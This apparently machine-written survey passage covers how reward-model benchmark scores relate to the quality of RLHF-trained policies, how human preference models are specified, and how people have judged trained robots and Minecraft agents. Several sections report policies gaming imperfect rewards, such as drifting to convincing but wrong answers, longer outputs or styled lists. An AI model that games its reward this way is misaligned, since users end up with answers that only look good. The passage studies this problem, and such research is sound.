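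They then used PPO to train a language model with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A comparison model trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Decent reward models, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the reward model benchmark, all brought the language model to about that level. Scores on the reward model benchmark could therefore be used to identify the poor reward models but not to rank the better ones.

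Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The biggest problem was a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the policy. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, and results dropped when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and train their own version to fit their setup. That is sensible, but the published score is then for a different reward model from the one the developer uses.

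### Right verdict, wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between two reward models of another type, language models that compare two answers, write out their reasoning and then name the better one. During training, the policy's answer earns +1 if the reward model prefers it to a reference answer and −1 otherwise.

The judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same policy with the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a mix of science, coding, instruction-following and general tests, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

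| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reason, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that came with a bad justification. In one example, a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer is comforting and includes a bulleted list, and the other is a cold paragraph about the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the comforting answer, but its justification is that the list is easier to scan. This verdict counts as a success in an accuracy test, but a policy trained on many like it can learn to write lists.

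Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reason is also sound. Its correlation with the trained policy's average performance was between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because they come from a handful of judges, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained themselves. On HelpSteer3, all of these judges had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided which justifications matched them, although it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 53.

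Their training experiment is more convincing. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it supervised averaged 57.6 instead of 58.1. When they rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts with sound reasons, its accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the policy averaged 59.7. These differences are small, but if accuracy were what mattered, a gain of 6.5 points should have improved the policy.

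The size of the reward model can matter in the same way. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 92.0% to 95.2%. But with the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, while with the largest its answers stayed about the same length. The largest also led to a maths score about 3% higher, though it made almost no difference to coding. They report that reward models with low benchmark scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy.

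### Two reward models with the same accuracy

A small example shows how equally accurate reward models can have opposite effects. Suppose somebody asks a language model to repair a spreadsheet formula, and it gives one of four answers. The table shows how often it gives each answer before training, the answer's true reward, and its scores from two reward models.

| Answer | Share at the start | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
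|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working repair | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Clumsy workaround | 35% | 0.8 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Convincing but wrong repair | 30% | −0.8 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Off-topic answer | 30% | −1 | −0.95 | −1 |

Four answers make six pairs. Each reward model ranks four of those pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 67%. Model 1 wrongly ranks the workaround below both bad answers. Model 2 wrongly ranks the convincing repair above both good ones.

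The average true reward starts at −0.21. With enough training, the policy almost always gives the answer with the highest score. With model 1, that answer is the working repair, so the true reward rises to nearly 1. With model 2, it is the wrong repair, so the true reward falls to nearly −0.8.

With best-of-n, however, which reward model does better depends on the number of drafts. With four drafts, the average true reward is −0.47 for model 1 and −0.42 for model 2, so both make things worse, but model 2 is slightly better. The working repair is missing from the four drafts 81% of the time, and model 1 then usually picks the wrong repair over the workaround. With 16 drafts, the average is 0.21 for model 1 and −0.79 for model 2.

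Model 1's mistake about the workaround actually helps in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why with a simplified language model that has a separate adjustable number for each answer. The higher the number, the more likely the answer. Training changes the number for answer y at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's current average reward. If we train on the true rewards in the table, the rate is 0.05·(1 + 0.21), or about 0.06, for the working repair and 0.35·(0.8 + 0.21), or about 0.35, for the workaround. The workaround gains almost six times as fast because the policy already gives it more often. The working repair's share drops from 5% to below 1% before it slowly recovers. Model 1 avoids this drop by giving the workaround a low score. Training on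 the true reward takes hundreds of times as long as training on Model 1 to make the working repair the usual answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model. Each prompt contained two requirements for the form of the answer, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at first, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. But partial credit can work better when the model almost never gets everything right at first.

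### A perfect ranking that hardly teaches

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor basis for training. Suppose a third reward model gives the four answers 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, in the right order, and gives −1 to gibberish, which the language model never writes. The reward model's accuracy is 100%, but the answers the language model does write all get nearly the same reward, so training does little to favor the better ones.

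Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward. They prove that the time training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

In the example, the variance is 0.72 for the true rewards and about 0.00008 for the third reward model, which makes the minimum time about 20 times as long. Stretching the scale would help, but the theory keeps all rewards between −1 and 1, and the gibberish is already at the lower end. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict the results of best-of-n better than those of RLHF.

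Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate number for each answer, like the one above. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a reward model with higher variance could work better than training on the true reward.

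The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A language model that often wrote gibberish would get a large variance from the third reward model and would quickly learn to stop. The same reward model can therefore train one language model well and another badly. Benchmarks that score reward models on their own can't show this. It may partly explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' results, although they didn't test it.

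### Counting only the errors that do harm

Shang and colleagues use their analysis to sort reward model errors by their effect on training. Rating a bad answer above the best one, as model 2 does, is harmful. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also be harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it. Underrating a mediocre answer, however, can help training.

Two kinds of error usually make little difference. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. This error does matter if the underrated answer is the best one. The other is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error hardly changes the outcome, but how rare the answer must be depends exponentially on the length of training. With long training, the policy can still find an answer that is both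 rare and overrated, much as the policies in Mirage's maze found the false goal.

They turn the first of these points into a harm-aware accuracy. Each test example has a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more rejected answers y⁻. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if every rejected answer scores below the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy is more lenient:

harm-aware accuracy = share of examples in which max r(y⁻) < max(r(y⁺), V)

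V is again the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt, and a sample of those answers gives an estimate of it. A wrong ranking no longer counts as an error if all the rejected answers score below V.

In the spreadsheet example, V is −0.855 for model 1. Both bad answers score below that, so neither of its errors counts and its harm-aware accuracy is 100%. For model 2, V is 0.29 and the wrong repair scores 1, so its accuracy stays at 67%. The new score correctly predicts which reward model is better for training. It would be misleading for best-of-4, where model 1's errors matter.

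To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to bring the improvement closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely writes didn't consistently help. Testing on RewardBench 2 was clearly less informative than testing on the prompts the policy trained on.

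A correlation below 0.4 is too weak for choosing a reward model with confidence. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward. For now, developers probably have to train a policy with each of several good reward models to find out which works best for RLHF.

### Who scores the language model?

In these studies, users rarely judged which policy was best. Wen et al. and Shang et al. both used another reward model as the true reward. Shang et al. found similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as the judge, which makes the result more robust but still doesn't involve users. Malik et al. relied mostly on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, which avoids the biases of a model judge but is a poor test of tone or tact.

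Whether a policy counts as improved can depend on who or what scores it. In the best run by Lai and colleagues, the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 61.7. All of that gain came from three benchmarks that language models score: WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge. The policy's scores fell slightly on the other five, which test maths, science, coding and following precise instructions. People might well prefer the new policy, but Lai and colleagues didn't ask them.

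A model judge may also share the reward model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used Arena-Hard too, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. In one experiment with their smallest reward model, they added a step that limits extreme rewards, which let training run longer before it became unstable. The policy's score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its score adjusted for the style of the answers fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the apparent gain came from style.

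All of these studies also assume one standard of quality for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) instead uses pairs of answers that differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs. Human annotators gave even the rejected answers at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting that user's needs. The best reward model picked the right answer at most 76% of the time in any subject area. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, because adding the user's raw history made standard reward models less accurate.

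Ma and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how well a policy serves these users. They report a significantly higher correlation than for existing benchmarks, with both best-of-n and PPO. Annotators checked the answers against lists of what each user wanted, and the users themselves never rated the answers.

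## Is there a true reward to measure against?

Measuring reward recovery or regret requires a true reward. With real people, researchers have to infer that reward from choices, using a preference model. Under the usual model, Bradley-Terry, people compare the total reward in each clip, called the partial return because it leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. If people compare something else, the inferred reward may differ from their true one.

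### What people compare

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random, though most people would surely prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each clip departs from the best decisions. This is regret again, applied to a clip instead of a policy:

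regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum is over the steps in the clip. V\*(s) is the highest expected return still available in state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest still available after taking action a there. If nothing depends on chance, this simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

If both clips start five steps from the goal, V\*(start) is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

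The partial-return model is the Bradley-Terry formula with exp(R₂ − R₁), where R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns. The regret model uses the clips' regrets instead, in reverse order because less regret is better:

probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

For the two clips, the partial-return model gives 50% and the regret model gives 98%. The models also differ in how they handle luck. A clip of somebody buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, so the clip's regret is also high.

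Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game, with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A van moves around a 10×10 grid and loses 1 or 2 points per step, depending on the road surface. It gets 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They described the points as dollars, let people drive the van, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

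| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability given to people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to people's actual answers, and the last column converts it back into a probability. Regret explains the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Some people answered that two clips were equally good, which neither model can predict with confidence. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

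The choice of model mattered less for behaviour. Rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set had fewer than about 90 comparisons, but with 180 or more, the rewards learned with either model always did. The researchers had taught the subjects the reward function, so the experiment shows how people turn a known reward into choices. It can't show that people have a reward function in mind when nobody has given them one.

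### What people believe about the machine

The regret model requires people to know, at least roughly, what the best decision would have been. *SP3O* (2026) raises this as an objection and proposes a model between the two, in which people need to know less about how the environment works.

People may also judge a clip by what they expect this particular machine to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Somebody who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and somebody who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the longer one, even if both people have the same reward. The paper's model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces the best possible policy with the policy the person imagines. In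 their study with human subjects, changing what subjects believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

A person who assumes the car will drive perfectly can teach it to take the cliff road and fall off, if its training will leave it imperfect. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that assuming a perfect agent was often not the best way to label clips. So comparisons that follow the regret model exactly can produce a bad policy, even though they would be ideal for recovering the reward.

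A system may be able to infer people's goals even when their beliefs affect their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the reward in a clip to their own estimate of what will follow, and shows that under this model a system can infer their goals whatever they believe. People probably judge text in a similar way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished answer by how they expect it to continue and by how good it could have been.

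### A wrong reward that works

Most methods for learning from comparisons still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what these methods learn if people actually judge by regret. The methods look for a number for each step such that the totals explain people's choices. If people choose by regret, the numbers that fit are the negatives of each step's regret, which make up the optimal advantage function:

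A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

For the robot that loses 1 point per step, the two functions look quite different:

| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

A robot that treats the advantage as its reward still walks straight to the goal. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. So the robot can collect at most 0, and only by always taking a best action. Knox and colleagues prove that the exact advantage function, used as a reward, always has the same best policies as the true reward. The advantage function is the true reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential.

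Reward recovery has therefore failed as measured by Euclidean distance, but regret is zero. The robot also learns faster, because the number for each step already takes the future into account. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the advantage function than on the true reward. Knox and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't need further training, since it can take the action with the highest advantage.

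The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose somebody builds a wall across the direct route. If the robot pushes against the wall, it stays where it is and gets a learned reward of 0, because that reward reflects where the action used to lead. Each step around the wall has a learned reward of −2, so the robot pushes against the wall forever. Under the true reward, each push would get −1, and the robot would go around.

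Approximation errors can also break the result in the original environment. The proof requires the best action in every state to have a value of exactly 0, but comparisons between equally long clips can't detect a constant added to every value. If the learned values are all too high by 1.5, a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so the robot never finishes. If the values are too low, every loop loses points, and the robot will try to end the task even when carrying on would be better.

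Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, comparing robots that trained on the learned function as a reward with robots that took the action it rated highest. The two performed differently in only 75 simulations. In 73 of these, the value of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding steps with a reward of 0 to the clips after the task has ended brings the best values closer to 0 but doesn't fully correct them.

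Language model training mostly avoids the problem because it treats each answer as a single step, so the same code works whether the reward model outputs a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues prefer to call the output an advantage, because a conversation usually continues after one answer and treating each answer as a single step is otherwise hard to justify. On their account, the score may already include the answer's expected effect on the rest of the conversation.

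### Training people to fit the model

One can try to make people behave more like the model instead of looking for a better model of people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with the delivery game. The table shows whether each one significantly moved people's answers towards the intended model.

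| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the true reward. Teaching is more practical, but calculating regret and then learning a second game seems to have tired people out. The last experiment replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

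The interventions usually led to better learned rewards, except in the group trained to use partial return in the original game. People in the control groups already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement there.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the person's reward as fixed and say that they change only how people express it. That is reasonable in an experiment where everybody has learned the same point values. When users report their own preferences, it is much harder to tell whether a new question has changed what they prefer or only how they report it. If two wordings lead to two different learned rewards, we can't tell from the data alone which one is true.

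### Small errors about the person

Any method that infers a reward from behaviour, including preference modelling, needs a model of the person, and no such model is exactly right. Most methods assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate and don't mind risk, despite a lot of evidence against both assumptions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can put the learned reward about half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. An error in the assumed reliability of the person is harmless because it only changes the scale of the learned reward.

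Suppose somebody can pay 900 now to receive 1,005 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the later reward is worth 904.5 to them. The deal gains them 4.5, and they accept it about 99% of the time. An observer who knows the payment is 900 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer a later reward of about 994, since 0.91·994 is also about 904.5. If a robot then uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor, it values the later reward at about 895 and turns down a deal the person wants.

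A robot that also plans with 0.91 would accept the deal, because the two errors cancel. Such errors therefore matter less when imitating someone in the same environment than when finding out what they want.

They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to almost the opposite reward. This is often less serious than it sounds. If somebody picks A over B 50.1% of the time but is observed doing so 49.9% of the time, the inferred preference flips, but if the preference is really that weak, little is lost by getting it wrong. A STARC distance still counts this as a complete reversal, because it ignores the reward's overall scale.

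*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) is more optimistic. It agrees that small errors can be disastrous in specially constructed cases, but proves that under certain assumptions the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this result uses Euclidean distance and assumes that only one reward fits the data best. In the example, the discount factor and the inferred reward are each wrong by about 1%, which is proportionate, but an error of that size was enough to reverse the decision.

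Better models of people should help. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of bias made it much harder to infer what they wanted than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A system that assumes they considered both will infer that they don't want the larger one.

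A system can't simply learn the bias and the reward together from the same behaviour. If somebody always drives to A, every trip fits two explanations: they like A and choose well, or they hate A and always choose the worst option. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem.

### Are coded rewards any better?

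Researchers can remove any doubt about what the true reward is by writing it themselves, but the reward they write may not describe anything that people want.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving cars. For nine of the functions, they could calculate the return of a trip that ends in a crash halfway and compare it with the return of leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher return.

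The researchers then asked how much risk each function accepts. Suppose a completed trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −900. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking are equally good when

100·p − 900·(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. This function would favour driving even if almost one trip in ten ended in a crash. None of the nine functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

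A designer could reply that a realistic crash penalty would teach the car never to move, because it crashes so often early in training. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves. The true reward would keep the realistic penalty throughout.

Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded ways of driving instead of results, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. They were therefore judging the reward partly by their own opinion of the driving.

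Researchers can still use a badly designed reward to test a learning method, since the test is whether the method recovers the reward they have hidden from it. But if that reward prefers crashing to parking, low regret under it is not evidence of good driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a coded reward against a person's own ranking of different behaviours, and warns that the check may mislead if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person thinks.

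### Judgement or reward as the standard

Sometimes no single reward function could be right, because the person has several priorities that conflict. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. The person may believe in both saving the most lives and protecting their family, and have no settled way of weighing the two. If the researcher insists on an answer, it will look the same in the data as one the person was sure of.

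Other priorities concern a whole policy and can't be divided into separate decisions. Someone may want a hospital's kidney allocation rule not to disadvantage older patients overall. Whether a 30-year-old or a 60-year-old should get the next kidney then depends on who gets the others. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from comparisons of single cases, however many the person answers. The person could still look at a year of the hospital's decisions and say they were unfair.

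This supports the view that a user's considered judgement is the standard, and that a reward function is only a model of it. The driving study supports it too, since nobody would conclude from the seven reward functions that crashing is better than staying parked. When a reward function so clearly contradicts a firm judgement, people correct the reward function.

However, many ratings do not reflect careful judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. They looked for people who answered inconsistently in two datasets of language model ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A reward function fitted to many answers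 can average out some of this noise, but it will also learn any bias the answers share.

A reward function also covers situations nobody has judged yet, which a robot needs in order to act. If the function is fixed in advance, the system can't improve its score by influencing the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system may have changed what a satisfied user wants. Users may also change their judgement later for better reasons than the system's influence.

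*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects both standards. It argues that a single number can't represent values that have no common measure, and that a person's preferences aren't automatically acceptable. It proposes that an AI system instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. This proposal is attractive for a system that serves the public, but less so for a robot that fetches one person's lunch.

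These objections show that a single rating shouldn't always be final. They are weaker evidence that there is a true reward behind the ratings, because a reward function is usually justified by other judgements from the same people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest signs that a preference is genuine, including that it stays the same over time and across different wordings, and that it predicts what the person chooses. There is much more reason to let a rating overrule a reward function if it passes such tests than if it is a quick answer to one question.

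It also helps if the person knows what the reward function recommends. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it. In some comparisons, most still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They might have changed their minds if the clumsy movement had finished an urgent job sooner. If that wouldn't have changed their minds, the reward function was missing something they cared about.

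## How have studies asked people to judge the policy itself?

Studies that ask people to judge a policy differ in who the judges are, what they see and what they are asked. The judge may be the user whose preferences the system learned, a hired stranger or an expert. Judges may watch a robot in person, watch a video of it or read a transcript, and they may answer a question about overall quality or about one aspect of it. Each of these choices can change which policy is judged best.

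### Rating a robot after teaching it

In the simplest design, the same person teaches the system and judges the result. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in a racing game to stay level with other cars. These tasks had no coded reward, so the evidence was a set of videos. Anybody can see from a video that the robot is doing backflips, but the videos provide no number for comparing backflips learned by different methods.

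Robotics researchers usually ask people for a numerical rating. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot a serving task. After each set of ten questions, they watched the movement that was best under the reward learned from their answers and rated how well it fitted their preferences from 1 to 5. They also answered ten more questions to test whether the learned reward predicted new choices. Before starting, participants wrote down their preference on each of five factors to encourage consistency. This probably made their answers steadier than an ordinary user's.

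*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) let people check the result while they were still teaching the robot. Participants taught a robot arm how to hand them things, and a small social robot how to express happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three movements at a time, and could press a button to see the movement the system currently predicted they would like best. At the end they rated how easy the method was and how well the robot had adapted to them. People in a pilot study had asked for a way to go back to earlier movements, so the researchers added a box where participants could keep a favourite, which also gave them something to compare the final movement with.

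A high rating means little on its own, because people may rate any robot highly if it avoids collisions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) therefore had users rate driving under three sets of reward weights. Most gave high ratings to the weights learned from their answers, low ratings to altered versions of those weights, and the lowest ratings to random weights. This comes close to testing reward recovery against the same users' ratings, because ratings fell as the weights moved away from the learned ones. But nobody knew the users' true weights, so the study couldn't measure how close the learned ones were. The learned weights also differed little between people, because legal driving covers only a small part of the possible rewards. The ratings may therefore show only that the system learned to drive acceptably, not that it learned what each person liked. Asking users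 to also rate driving learned from someone else's answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

Because people's true reward weights are unknown, *CRED* (2026) told participants what to prefer: a robot arm should avoid passing over electronics, and a mobile robot should avoid asphalt roads. The researchers could then score the learned rewards for accuracy, but participants rated only the workload and how easy it was to choose, not the robot's final behaviour. Even if they had rated it, they would have been judging whether the robot followed the instructions. It is hard to get both an exact weight error and a genuine personal rating from the same study, because researchers don't know the true weights behind users' own preferences.

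### Choosing between two recordings

Many studies ask for a choice between two policies instead of a rating. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons to train and evaluate policies for a pair of simulated robot hands on tasks such as throwing objects and opening bottles. Hands trained only on a coded task reward often did the job with twisted or overstretched fingers. Five people watched pairs of videos and said which looked more human-like, or that they weren't sure. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,000 such answers per round and added its score to the task reward. After four rounds, the same five people compared the new policies with the original ones, in 500 trials for each row of the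 table.

| | New policy preferred | Original preferred | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| After four rounds, unfamiliar tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

Excluding undecided trials, the new policies won 53% of the time after one round and 73% after four. Many answers were undecided partly because people were told to choose only when they saw a clear difference. The five judges had also supplied the training data, so the result shows that the policies suited them, but other people might have a different idea of how a human hand moves.

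*Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) used different people to provide the preferences and to judge the resulting policy. The researchers chose between paths for a navigating robot, according to a goal they had set for each scene. Online participants then watched 16 videos of the resulting behaviour and rated, on a seven-point scale, how competent the robot seemed and how wary they were of it. These ratings measure a general impression, not whether the robot learned what the researchers wanted. Participants who didn't finish the videos gave significantly different ratings from those who only occasionally skipped the ending. A robot's worst mistake may come in the last few seconds, so it is worth recording how much of each video people watch.

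### A tournament in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used comparisons to rank many systems at once. The organisers chose four tasks in the video game Minecraft that are easy to describe but hard to express as a formula:

- find a cave;
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build a pen beside a village house and put two animals of the same kind in it;
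- build a house in the style of the village without harming the village.

The original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), argues that any measure other than human judgement would probably need a formal specification, which such tasks lack. It also warns that human evaluations vary, so repeating one will not give exactly the same numbers.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, which 63 teams entered. Crowd workers watched videos of two players attempting the same task and said which had done it better, or called it a draw. Workers needed a long record of accepted work and had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. They also had to justify each choice in writing, which helped the organisers find and remove 417 poor answers. That left 3,049 comparisons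 from 65 people.

The table shows some of the scores, which the organisers normalised within each task so that 0 is average for that competition. The human players were two of the researchers.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
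| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The human players and the random agent are a useful check on the judges. If the judges had ranked the random agent in the middle, there would be no reason to trust the rest of their ranking.

Averaging across tasks can hide large differences in how well a policy does on each one. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the winner of the first competition averaged 0.67 because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, and it was close to average on the other three. The runner-up averaged 0.61 and was far better than the winner at finding caves and penning animals.

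In the second competition, judges called 28% to 44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task, compared with 80% in the first. The organisers had also switched from contractors to crowd workers, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from better players rather than more decisive judges.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The BASALT comparisons covered 17 players, who form 136 possible pairs. Each pair averaged fewer than six comparisons on each of the four tasks. This is far too few to decide which of two players is better, so the organisers needed a statistical model to combine results from different pairs.

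One option is the Bradley-Terry model, with a single score s for each policy in place of a clip's total reward. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 60%. Each result implies a score difference of 0.41 (70 points on the Elo scale from chess), so X should be 0.81 above Z and beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If people actually choose Z over X half the time, no set of scores fits all three results. This can happen when people pay attention to different qualities in different pairings.

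BASALT used TrueSkill, which stores an estimated skill μ for each player and a standard deviation σ for how uncertain that estimate is. In its basic form,

probability that 1 beats 2 = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

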